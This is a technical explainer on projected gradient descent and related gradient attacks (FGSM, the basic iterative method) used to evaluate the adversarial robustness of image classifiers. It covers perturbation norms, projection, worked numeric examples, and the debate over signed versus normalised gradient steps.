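# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial attack: signed steps, step counts and guidance from a second model

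## What the attack tries to find, and what its failure shows

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from ones it gets right. Researchers use it mostly to test image classifiers. A team that claims to have built a robust model runs PGD against it and reports how many test images the model still classifies correctly. The procedure starts at or near an image, computes how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, moves the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error, pulls the result back if it is too far from the original, and repeats. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls attacks that alter the inputs of a finished model evasion attacks, to distinguish them from poisoning attacks, which interfere with training.

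### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, here the list of an image's pixel values, and returns K numbers called logits, z_1 to z_K. Its prediction is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the correct class y receives little probability:

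L(f(x), y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 1.41 if the second is.

Training and attacking use this same loss but vary different things. Training holds the images fixed, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and changes the weights so that the loss falls. An attack holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the pixels so that the loss rises. The second gradient has one entry per pixel value. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

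∇_x L = −(1 − p_y) ∇_x z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇_x z_i

A step along this direction therefore pushes the correct logit down and the wrong logits up, with a harder push on the likelier wrong classes. In the three-class example, with the first class correct, the weights are 0.33 on the correct logit and 0.24 and 0.09 on the others. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, all these weights approach zero. This is one way gradient masking arises, where adversarial inputs exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

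### The ball of allowed perturbations

Write δ for the perturbation, the change added to x. The attack addresses the problem

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

where ε is the budget and the norm ‖·‖_p fixes how to measure the size of a change. All perturbations within the budget form the l_p ball. The attacked input x + δ must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1 once the pixels are on that scale.

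Three norms are common. The l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, the l_2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For example, changing a grey image of three pixels from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.56, 0.14, 0.83) gives the perturbation δ = (0.06, −0.06, 0.03). Its l_∞ norm is 0.06, its l_2 norm is 0.09 and its l_1 norm is 0.15, so a budget of 0.1 allows it under l_∞ and l_2 but not under l_1.

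| Norm | Size of δ = (0.06, −0.06, 0.03) | Within ε = 0.1? | Largest equal change to all three pixels | Shape of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 0.06 | yes | 0.100 | cube |
| l_2 | 0.09 | yes | 0.058 | sphere |
| l_1 | 0.15 | no | 0.033 | octahedron |

The fourth column shows why the same ε means different things under different norms. In the l_∞ ball, every pixel can change by the full ε at once, while under the l_1 norm, changing one pixel reduces how much the others can change. The difference grows with the number of coordinates. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. Changing every number by ε produces a perturbation with an l_2 length of about 55ε.

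Most work on PGD uses the l_∞ ball, and the usual budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by at most 8. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers write the same budget as 8, and others as 0.031. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses 4/255, following a public ranking of robust models.

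The budget ε has to be small because the problem keeps the label y fixed. If a perturbation could turn a cat into a dog, the answer "dog" would not be an error. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) therefore requires ε to be small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme case of an adversary who may change each pixel by more than half its range. Such an adversary can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

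Real attackers don't have to stay inside an l_p ball. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this setting highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. A model that withstands attacks inside the ball may still fail against attacks outside it.

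### An error, a high loss, and the highest loss

The problem as stated is to find the largest loss in the ball, but the person running the attack often doesn't need that, and papers tend to conflate three aims. The easiest is to cause any misclassification, so the search can stop at the first perturbation that lifts some wrong logit above the correct one. Another is to reach a high loss, which matters when the perturbed images are used for training, since the loss drives the change in the weights. The hardest is to find the true maximum over the whole ball. A deep network's loss has many local maxima as a function of its input, so a method that climbs along gradients can end on one that is lower than the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst perturbation.

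The perturbation with the highest loss does not always cause an error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, which can be illustrated with ten classes. Suppose one perturbation leads the model to give the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still right, but the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Suppose a second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51. The prediction is then wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. If these were the only two choices, a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would pick the first, and the evaluator would record the model as robust on that image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the general point that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the classification error is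 zero.

With K classes, a loss above log K guarantees a misclassification, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have more than 1/K. A loss below log 2 means the prediction is correct, because the correct class has more than half the probability. Between these values, the loss alone does not determine whether the model is wrong. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

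Using the margin z_j − z_y at the attacked input as the objective for each wrong class j removes the ambiguity, because a positive margin means the input is misclassified. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin over all wrong classes and all perturbations in the ball is positive, the perturbation that attains it produces an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists for that image. The proof concerns the global maximum, but a gradient method applied to the margin can stop at a local one, as it can with cross-entropy.

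In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models, the same variant of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% when it maximised cross-entropy and 50.42% when it maximised the margin. Vanishing gradients probably account for part of that gap, so the gap cannot be used to estimate how often outputs like those in the counterexample occur.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with no perturbation. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Nobody can check every perturbation, because even if each colour value may take only the 17 whole-number levels within 8 of the original, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3072 versions, which is a number with about 3,780 digits. Random sampling also helps little. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails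 once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Evaluators therefore use an attack to search for failures, and report the share of images on which it finds none.

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the perturbed image, but a failed attack may mean either that the ball contains no adversarial example or that the attack missed one. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A stronger attack can only lower this bound towards the true value.

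Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unperturbed images, 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same throughout, so the ten-point difference between the one-step and twenty-step results comes from the attacks.

Other published figures have fallen much further. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several defences with attacks that do not rely on the model's exact gradients. The robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to below 10%, and that of a denoising defence for ImageNet fell from 75% to zero. An adversarially trained network's 47% barely changed. Croce and Hein later applied a fixed set of attacks to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case, the version of the set that used more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than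 the original paper had reported. PGD can also overestimate robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a bound more than 22 percentage points below PGD's on an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits.

Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and each failed attempt rules out only one. They add that attacks often fail because whoever ran them made a correctable mistake. An evaluator can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it withstands all of them, but the result is still an upper bound.

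A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a particular image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. If a method certifies 30 images out of 100 and an attack breaks 45, robust accuracy lies between 30% and 55%, and the other 25 images are undecided. This gap was wide when Carlini and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, because exact verification was often intractable even for modestly sized networks. A certificate also covers only the images it was computed for. According to NIST, widely used machine-learning algorithms had no information-theoretic security proofs of the kind possible in cryptography as of 2025, so most defences relied on empirical evidence.

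### What the attacker knows, and where the attack enters training

A model's accuracy under attack means little unless the limit on the perturbation and the attacker's level of access are also stated. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under l_∞ perturbations with ε = 0.031, when the attacker has full white-box access.

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute the gradients that PGD in its ordinary form requires. Any lesser access is called black-box. A black-box attacker may be able to query the model and see its output probabilities or only the predicted label, or may be unable to query it at all. Evaluations normally grant white-box access even if a real attacker would lack it, following the cryptographic rule that a system's security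 should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that is robust to every white-box attack within a given ball is also robust to black-box attacks within that ball, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and it works by raising the loss on the correct label y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a particular wrong class t, and it typically works by lowering the loss on t. Any targeted success is also an untargeted one, so an evaluator can build an untargeted attack by targeting each wrong class in turn and keeping the best result.

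An attacker who lacks the target model's gradients can compute a perturbation on a second model and try it on the target. A perturbation that also fools the target is said to transfer. Success depends heavily on the second model. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against seven PGD steps that used its own gradients. It kept 64.2% against perturbations from an independently trained copy and 86.0% against those from a copy trained only on unperturbed images, just below its accuracy on clean images.

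The attack has a second use, inside training. Adversarial training is the practice of training a model on inputs that an attack has perturbed, and Mądry and colleagues express it as a min-max problem over the weights θ:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack from the start of this section, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the algorithm runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with their perturbed versions, and updates the weights to reduce the loss on them. If the loss were small at the true inner maximum, no perturbation in the ball could fool the model on that image. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so training doesn't guarantee this, and the model's robustness still needs to be tested.

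Minimising cross-entropy is a sound way to reduce mistakes because cross-entropy, with the logarithm taken to base 2, is an upper bound on the classification error, but raising that bound doesn't necessarily cause mistakes. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin while the defender minimises cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 they report robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, without the late decline in robust test accuracy that often occurs with the standard method. Using cross-entropy for both sides is therefore a flaw in theory, but in these experiments correcting it did not make the model markedly more robust.

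## From one signed step to projected gradient descent, 2014 to 2017

Maximising a deep network's loss exactly over the whole ball usually takes too much computation. Very close to the original image, though, the loss is almost linear in the pixels, and a linear function is easy to maximise. The gradient attacks of 2014 to 2017 all use this approximation. The first attack applied it once and moved the full allowed distance in a single step, while later attacks apply it many times over short distances.

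### The best step for a linear loss

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, with one entry g_i per pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g·δ, where g·δ = Σ_i g_i δ_i

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as the budget allows. Under the l_∞ norm each coordinate has its own limit, |δ_i| ≤ ε, so the attacker can choose them one by one. The product g_i δ_i is largest at δ_i = ε when g_i is positive and at δ_i = −ε when g_i is negative. Either way it equals ε|g_i|. The best perturbation and its gain are therefore

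δ = ε sign(g), g·δ = ε Σ_i |g_i| = ε‖g‖_1

The size of a gradient entry determines how much its coordinate adds to the loss, but not how far the coordinate should move.

If the gradient is g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the signed step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and it gains 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. A raw gradient step keeps the proportions of g, so the largest one that fits in the cube is 0.2g = (0.1, −0.04, 0.02), which gains 0.05 + 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.06. It gains less because it leaves most of the budget for the second and third coordinates unused.

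The difference can be much larger in an image. Suppose one of the 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image is 1 and all the others are 0.01. The signed step gains about 31.7ε and the scaled raw step about 1.3ε. If all the entries have the same size, the two steps are identical. This comparison covers only a single step on a linear loss, and researchers have since disputed whether the advantage holds over many steps.

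Under the other two norms, a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. Under l_2, g·δ is at most ‖g‖_2 ‖δ‖_2 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when δ points along g, so the best step is the normalised gradient εg/‖g‖_2. Under l_1, a change of a given size uses the same amount of ε on any coordinate, so the best step puts all of ε on the coordinate with the largest |g_i|. If several coordinates tie for the largest |g_i|, any split among them is equally good.

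| Step | δ for g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), ε = 0.1 | Linear gain | Formula for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, l_∞ ball | (0.100, −0.100, 0.100) | 0.080 | ε‖g‖_1 |
| Raw gradient scaled to the l_∞ ball | (0.100, −0.040, 0.020) | 0.060 | ε‖g‖_2² / ‖g‖_∞ |
| Normalised gradient, l_2 ball | (0.091, −0.037, 0.018) | 0.055 | ε‖g‖_2 |
| Largest coordinate, l_1 ball | (0.100, 0, 0) | 0.050 | ε‖g‖_∞ |

Only the first two rows can be compared directly, because they use the same ball. The l_2 and l_1 balls of the same ε are smaller, so their lower gains don't show that those steps are worse.

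For all three norms, the best linear gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient g. The dual norm is the largest value that g·v can take when ‖v‖_p ≤ 1. It equals the l_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l_∞ and l_1 are dual to each other and l_2 is its own dual. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) applies the same rule to networks that imitate numerical solvers of differential equations. The loss there is the gap between the network's output and the solver's, and the derivation still holds because it doesn't depend on classes or labels.

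*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives names to the two steps based on the normalised gradient. The l_2 version is "Fast Gradient L_2", and the version that divides by the largest entry is "Fast Gradient L_∞". Despite its name, the latter is the raw step in the second row of the table, not the signed one. The formula for the signed method in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack library, omits the sign and adds ε times the gradient itself. With the g above, that formula gives a gain of only 0.03, and a gradient ten times smaller would make the step ten times smaller.

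### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the signed step as an attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient, which backpropagation computes in a single backward pass. The earlier method used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to solve a constrained optimisation problem for every image, which required too much computation for routine use in training.

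The method came out of an argument about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas other researchers had suspected that they were too non-linear. A linear model scores an input x by w·x, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Among perturbations with an l_∞ size of at most ε, the signed perturbation ε sign(w) changes the score most. With n coordinates and an average weight size of m, the change is εmn, so the effect grows in proportion to n while the l_∞ size stays at ε.

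For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the score moves by about 0.96. If every coordinate moved the same distance in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical change would be about 0.02. The argument extends to networks because engineers choose components such as rectified linear units for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes training easier. A perturbation that harms a linear model should therefore also harm a network.

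For logistic regression, a two-class model whose loss depends only on a linear score, the signed step is exactly the worst perturbation in the ball, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere in the ball. On handwritten 3s and 7s, a signed step with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised such a model's error from 1.6% to 99%.

For networks the step is only an approximation, but it worked well. At the same ε, a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of perturbed handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1. The MNIST budget is much larger than 8/255, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it because MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or blank. The CIFAR-10 budget is not directly comparable with 8/255 because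 they had rescaled the pixels.

A control experiment tested the effect of the perturbation's direction separately from its size. A maxout network trained on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples.

The success of the attack is limited evidence for the linear explanation, because a gradient can point in a useful direction even if the network stops being linear a short distance away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. A network of rectified linear units divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function on each. If the explanation held in its simple form, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was more non-linear along the FGSM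 direction than along a random one. This counts against the explanation, but FGSM can still work because it only needs the loss to be higher at the end of the step. The result also shows why one gradient may not be enough, since the gradient can change between x and the edge of the ball.

### Repeating the step

The obvious remedy is to take a shorter step, recompute the gradient at the new point, and continue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method. Their main question was whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, and they needed several attacks to compare. The method starts at the clean image and repeats the update

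x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α sign(∇_x L(f(x_t), y)) )

where α is the step size. Clip brings each pixel back to within ε of its original value and keeps it between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on that scale and took slightly more steps than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the ball, for example 10 steps at ε = 8.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the classifier Inception v3 and budgets (ε) from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and fell towards zero only as ε approached 128, where people could not recognise the pictures either. At every budget below 48, the basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, with finer perturbations that left the content visible. Above 48 it stopped improving. Its advantage was largest at the budgets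 that matter for an attack, and the researchers restricted their later experiments to budgets of at most 16.

They also tried a targeted version, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often only changes the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The targeted version picks the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability and subtracts the signed gradient of the loss on that class, so the label may change from a dog to an aeroplane. This attack caused the network to misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

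### A random start and a new name

The basic iterative method always starts at the clean image and contains no randomness, so running it again gives the same result. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues kept the update but started from a point drawn uniformly from the l_∞ ball around the image. Because each run can then take a different path, an evaluator can restart the attack several times and keep the worst result for each image. The 2017 experiments used many such runs to study the points the attack reaches. During adversarial training, one start per image is enough because the image gets a new one each epoch.

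The name projected gradient descent comes from optimisation, where problems are usually stated as minimisation. An attack that raises the loss L lowers −L, and Mądry and colleagues described the repeated signed step as essentially projected gradient descent on the negative loss. "Projected" refers to the return to the ball after each step. The textbook method uses the raw gradient, and Sun still reserves "standard PGD" for that version, calling the version with the dual-norm step "steepest". In most of the literature on adversarial examples, PGD without qualification means the signed version. Mądry and colleagues said they used the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose.

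Sources also differ on where PGD starts. Another attack library, documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), implements the basic iterative method as PGD with the l_∞ norm and no random initialisation. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, use the name PGD for an attack that starts at the clean image and follows the normalised gradient. A result for "PGD" is therefore hard to reproduce unless the paper also states the norm, the step rule and the starting point.

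An attack must start away from the clean image if its loss measures how far the output has moved from the clean output. Such a loss has its minimum at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero and the attack cannot move, as Sun points out. Cross-entropy does not generally have this problem. For a single step, a random start had mixed effects in 2017. It lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network under FGSM from 32.7% to 25.1%, but raised that of the network trained on PGD examples from 56.1% to 60.3%.

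Repeating the step made a much larger difference, and seven PGD steps reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 4.1%. Mądry and colleagues had also trained a third network on FGSM examples. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM examples, but its accuracy under seven steps of PGD was 0.0%. FGSM generates such a restricted set of perturbations that the network had learned to recognise only those. A test with FGSM alone would have suggested nearly perfect robustness. For small budgets, FGSM and PGD often find similar examples, because the loss stays close to linear throughout the ball.

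### The algorithm line by line

The usual l_∞ version of projected gradient descent takes an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, its label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T.

1. Start. Draw each coordinate of δ_0 uniformly from the interval between −ε and ε, and set x_0 = x + δ_0, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The basic iterative method uses δ_0 = 0.
2. Gradient. Run the model on x_t and compute g_t = ∇_x L(f(x_t), y) by backpropagation.
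3. Step. Set u = x_t + α sign(g_t).
4. Projection. Replace each u_i by min(max(u_i, x_i − ε), x_i + ε).
5. Clipping. Replace each u_i by min(max(u_i, 0), 1), and call the result x_{t+1}.
6. Repetition. Return to line 2 until T updates are complete.
7. Output. Return one of the points visited.

The attack has hardly changed since. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tests small networks on pictures of clothing using the same uniform start, signed step, projection and clipping, and keeps the worst result from three restarts for each image.

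Line 7 can return any of several points. The simplest option is the last point, x_T. Another is the first point that the model misclassifies, which saves computation and tends to give a smaller perturbation. Wu and colleagues stop at the first point that fools all the models under attack, and return the last point if none does. They had entered a competition that scored each successful image by the size of its perturbation and gave each failure a fixed penalty, so stopping early helped their score. A third option is the point with the highest loss so far, which suits attacks that aim for a high loss rather than just an error. When measuring robust accuracy, researchers count an image as broken if any point on the path fools the model, even if the last one does not.

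Projection means replacing a point outside the ball by the nearest point inside it, with nearness measured by straight-line distance. The formula depends on the ball. Writing δ for the perturbation after the step:

- In the l_∞ ball, each δ_i becomes min(max(δ_i, −ε), ε), independently of the rest.
- In the l_2 ball, δ becomes δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖_2), so the whole vector shrinks and keeps its direction.
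- In the l_1 ball, every coordinate moves towards zero by the same amount τ and stops if it gets there. The algorithm chooses τ so that the absolute values sum to ε.

With ε = 0.1, the point (0.12, −0.06, 0.02) lies outside all three balls. The l_∞ projection reduces only the first coordinate, giving (0.10, −0.06, 0.02). The l_2 projection multiplies every coordinate by 0.74, giving (0.088, −0.044, 0.015). The l_1 projection moves each coordinate toward zero by τ = 0.04, stopping at zero, and gives (0.08, −0.02, 0). Each projection leaves points inside its ball unchanged.

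Clipping to valid pixel values adds a second constraint. In the l_∞ case, both constraints limit each coordinate to an interval, so lines 4 and 5 together find the nearest point that satisfies both. In the l_2 case, rescaling and then clipping still gives an allowed point, because clipping never moves the point farther from x. However, it may not be the allowed point nearest to the one the step produced.

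### Three steps by hand

A small example shows the parts working together. Let x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and suppose that a perturbation δ raises the loss by

0.5δ_1 − 0.2δ_2 + 0.1δ_3 − δ_3²

At δ = 0 the gradient is g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), as before. Because of the squared term, the third gradient entry is 0.1 − 2δ_3, which is negative when δ_3 exceeds 0.05. The random start in this example is (0.03, 0.01, −0.02).

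| Update | Signs of the gradient | δ after the step | δ after projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0.03, 0.01, −0.02) | 0.0106 |
| 1 | +, −, + | (0.07, −0.03, 0.02) | (0.07, −0.03, 0.02) | 0.0426 |
| 2 | +, −, + | (0.11, −0.07, 0.06) | (0.10, −0.07, 0.06) | 0.0664 |
| 3 | +, −, − | (0.14, −0.11, 0.02) | (0.10, −0.10, 0.02) | 0.0716 |

The first coordinate reaches the bound in the second update, and the second coordinate reaches it in the third. Both stay there because their gradients keep pointing outwards. The third coordinate goes past 0.05 and then reverses. After three updates, the attacked image is (0.60, 0.10, 0.82), with every value in the valid range. If the third pixel had started at 0.97, clipping would have limited its rise to 0.03.

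FGSM from the clean image goes to (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.08, but it rises by only 0.0700 because the third coordinate has gone too far. Three short steps do slightly better. The largest possible rise is 0.0725, at δ_3 = 0.05, but PGD with this step size never reaches it from this start. The fourth update returns the third coordinate to 0.06, for a rise of 0.0724, and the fifth moves it back to 0.02, for a rise of 0.0716. Further updates keep alternating between these two values, so the last point is better after an even number of updates than after an odd number. An attack that keeps the point with the highest loss so far avoids this problem.

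### What projection costs

Projection adds almost no computing time, because clipping takes a few comparisons per pixel while the gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. But projection can undo an update's progress. In the example, the third update would have moved the first coordinate by 0.04, and projection cancelled the whole move.

For signed steps in the l_∞ ball, this can slow the attack but cannot make it move against the gradient. After clipping, each coordinate has either moved in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry or not moved at all, so the linear estimate of the gain in loss is never negative. When an update lowers the loss, the cause is the curvature of the loss within the step, as in the fifth update above.

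Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, counted how often projected updates fail to improve an attack's objective. Test-time adaptation lets a deployed model adjust itself to the unlabelled images it receives. In their study, an attacker submits perturbed images to such a model to make it misclassify other people's images that carry a chosen trigger pattern. The attack makes 500 updates under an l_∞ budget of 16/255. Across five adaptation methods on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, between 3.18% and 3.41% of the projected updates failed to improve the objective. Discarding those updates lowered the success rate, which was between about 90% and 96%, by up to 0.38 percentage points.

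The experiment did not isolate the effect of projection, because Nguyen and Nguyen made no run without it. Their steps were also unsigned and followed a blend of two gradients, one for making the attack succeed and one for keeping it inconspicuous, so some of the failures may have come from the blending or the step length. The 3% is best read as an upper limit on how often projection made an update fail in that attack. It does not measure how much projection reduced the progress of the updates that succeeded.

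## Whether the sign is needed: the dispute up to 2026

The signed step's advantage on a linear loss may not hold for PGD, because PGD takes several steps on a curved loss and clips after each one. Following the gradient itself might work better. Researchers were still using both kinds of step in 2026.

### What the sign contributes

Inside the l_∞ ball, no perturbation raises a linear loss more than ε sign(g) does. Taking the sign also makes the step independent of the gradient's scale, which for cross-entropy shrinks with 1 − p_y. Suppose two images differ only in the probability of the correct class, 0.67 for one and 0.999 for the other. The raw gradient step is then 330 times shorter on the second image, so a step size that suits the first hardly moves the second. The signed step moves every coordinate of both by α.

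Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, ran into this scale problem when they tuned their attacks. For the signed step they tried seven step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε. For raw steps they had to search from 1 to 30,000 and beyond, because gradients with respect to pixels are so small. However, dividing the whole gradient by its length also removes the scale while keeping the direction. The scale problem is therefore a reason to normalise the gradient, but not necessarily by taking its sign.

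Signed steps also move coordinates to the boundary faster. A coordinate that starts at its clean value and keeps the same gradient sign reaches the boundary in about ε/α signed steps, however small its gradient is. With raw steps, a coordinate whose gradient is a hundredth of the largest moves only a hundredth as far. This matters because the best perturbation for a linear loss has every coordinate at the boundary, and in a small ball most coordinates of a strong perturbation probably belong there too.

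### What the sign discards

The signed step moves a coordinate with a gradient entry of 0.5 exactly as far as one with an entry of 0.001. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, add that it allows very few directions. In two dimensions they count eight: four diagonals, and four directions along the axes that occur only when one gradient entry is exactly zero. The count alone is a weak objection for images, since a gradient with 3,072 non-zero entries allows 2^3072 sign patterns. Even so, the signed step can point well away from the gradient.

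Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measured how far. For a gradient with n non-zero entries, the cosine of the angle θ between g and sign(g) is

cos θ = g·sign(g) / (‖g‖_2 ‖sign(g)‖_2) = ‖g‖_1 / (√n ‖g‖_2)

The cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is 1 if all n entries of the gradient have the same size, and it falls towards 1/√n if one entry dominates. For g = (0.5, 0.1) it is 0.83, an angle of 33.7 degrees. On four ImageNet classifiers, the average cosine during the basic iterative method was between 0.59 and 0.63 (51 to 54 degrees). Normally distributed gradient entries would give about 0.80, so a minority of pixels probably accounts for much of the gradient's length.

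Cheng and colleagues proposed two replacements for the sign. Their N variant rescales the gradient to the l_2 length of the signed step, which raised the average cosine to 0.98 or 0.99. Their K variant scales the gradient so that the coordinate at a given rank by gradient size moves by exactly α. Coordinates with larger gradients move farther, and those with smaller gradients move less. The K variant's steps were about 1.7 times as long as signed steps, with a cosine of 0.90 to 0.92.

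Yuan and colleagues also multiply the gradient by a constant. In one version they find the constant by trial on separate images. In another, small trained networks compute a new constant for each image at each step. These constants averaged about 8, close to the value found by trial, but varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 4.

### Why a low cosine can still be best in a cube

The rise in a linear loss from a step δ is ‖g‖_2 ‖δ‖_2 cos θ, where θ is now the angle between g and δ. Cheng and colleagues conclude that, of two steps of equal length, the one closer in direction to the gradient raises the loss more. This is correct until clipping begins, but the l_∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, not the l_2 length of the perturbation. The corners of the cube are its farthest points from the centre, and the signed perturbation's extra length more than makes up for its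 larger angle to g.

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where one gradient entry was a hundred times as large as each of the others, the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is only 0.50, yet the signed step gained far more than the raw one.

The same thing happens over several steps. Suppose the loss is linear with gradient g = (0.5, 0.1), and each attack takes ten steps from the clean image with α = ε/10. Each signed step moves both coordinates by 0.1ε. Each step of the N variant has the same length but moves the first coordinate by 0.139ε and the second by 0.028ε.

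| | Signed: δ | Signed: rise in loss | N variant: δ after clipping | N variant: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 steps | (0.50ε, 0.50ε) | 0.300ε | (0.69ε, 0.14ε) | 0.361ε |
| After 8 steps | (0.80ε, 0.80ε) | 0.480ε | (1.00ε, 0.22ε) | 0.522ε |
| After 10 steps | (1.00ε, 1.00ε) | 0.600ε | (1.00ε, 0.28ε) | 0.528ε |

The N variant leads until its first coordinate reaches the boundary at the eighth step. After that, only its second coordinate can move, and it moves slowly, so the signed attack overtakes it at the ninth step. The signed attack finishes with the higher loss even though its total perturbation has a cosine of 0.83 with the gradient, compared with nearly 1 for the N variant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that clipping complicates their comparison, but argue that a clipped gradient step still tends to lie closer to the gradient than a signed step does. In this example,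 however, the perturbation closer to the gradient produces the lower loss.

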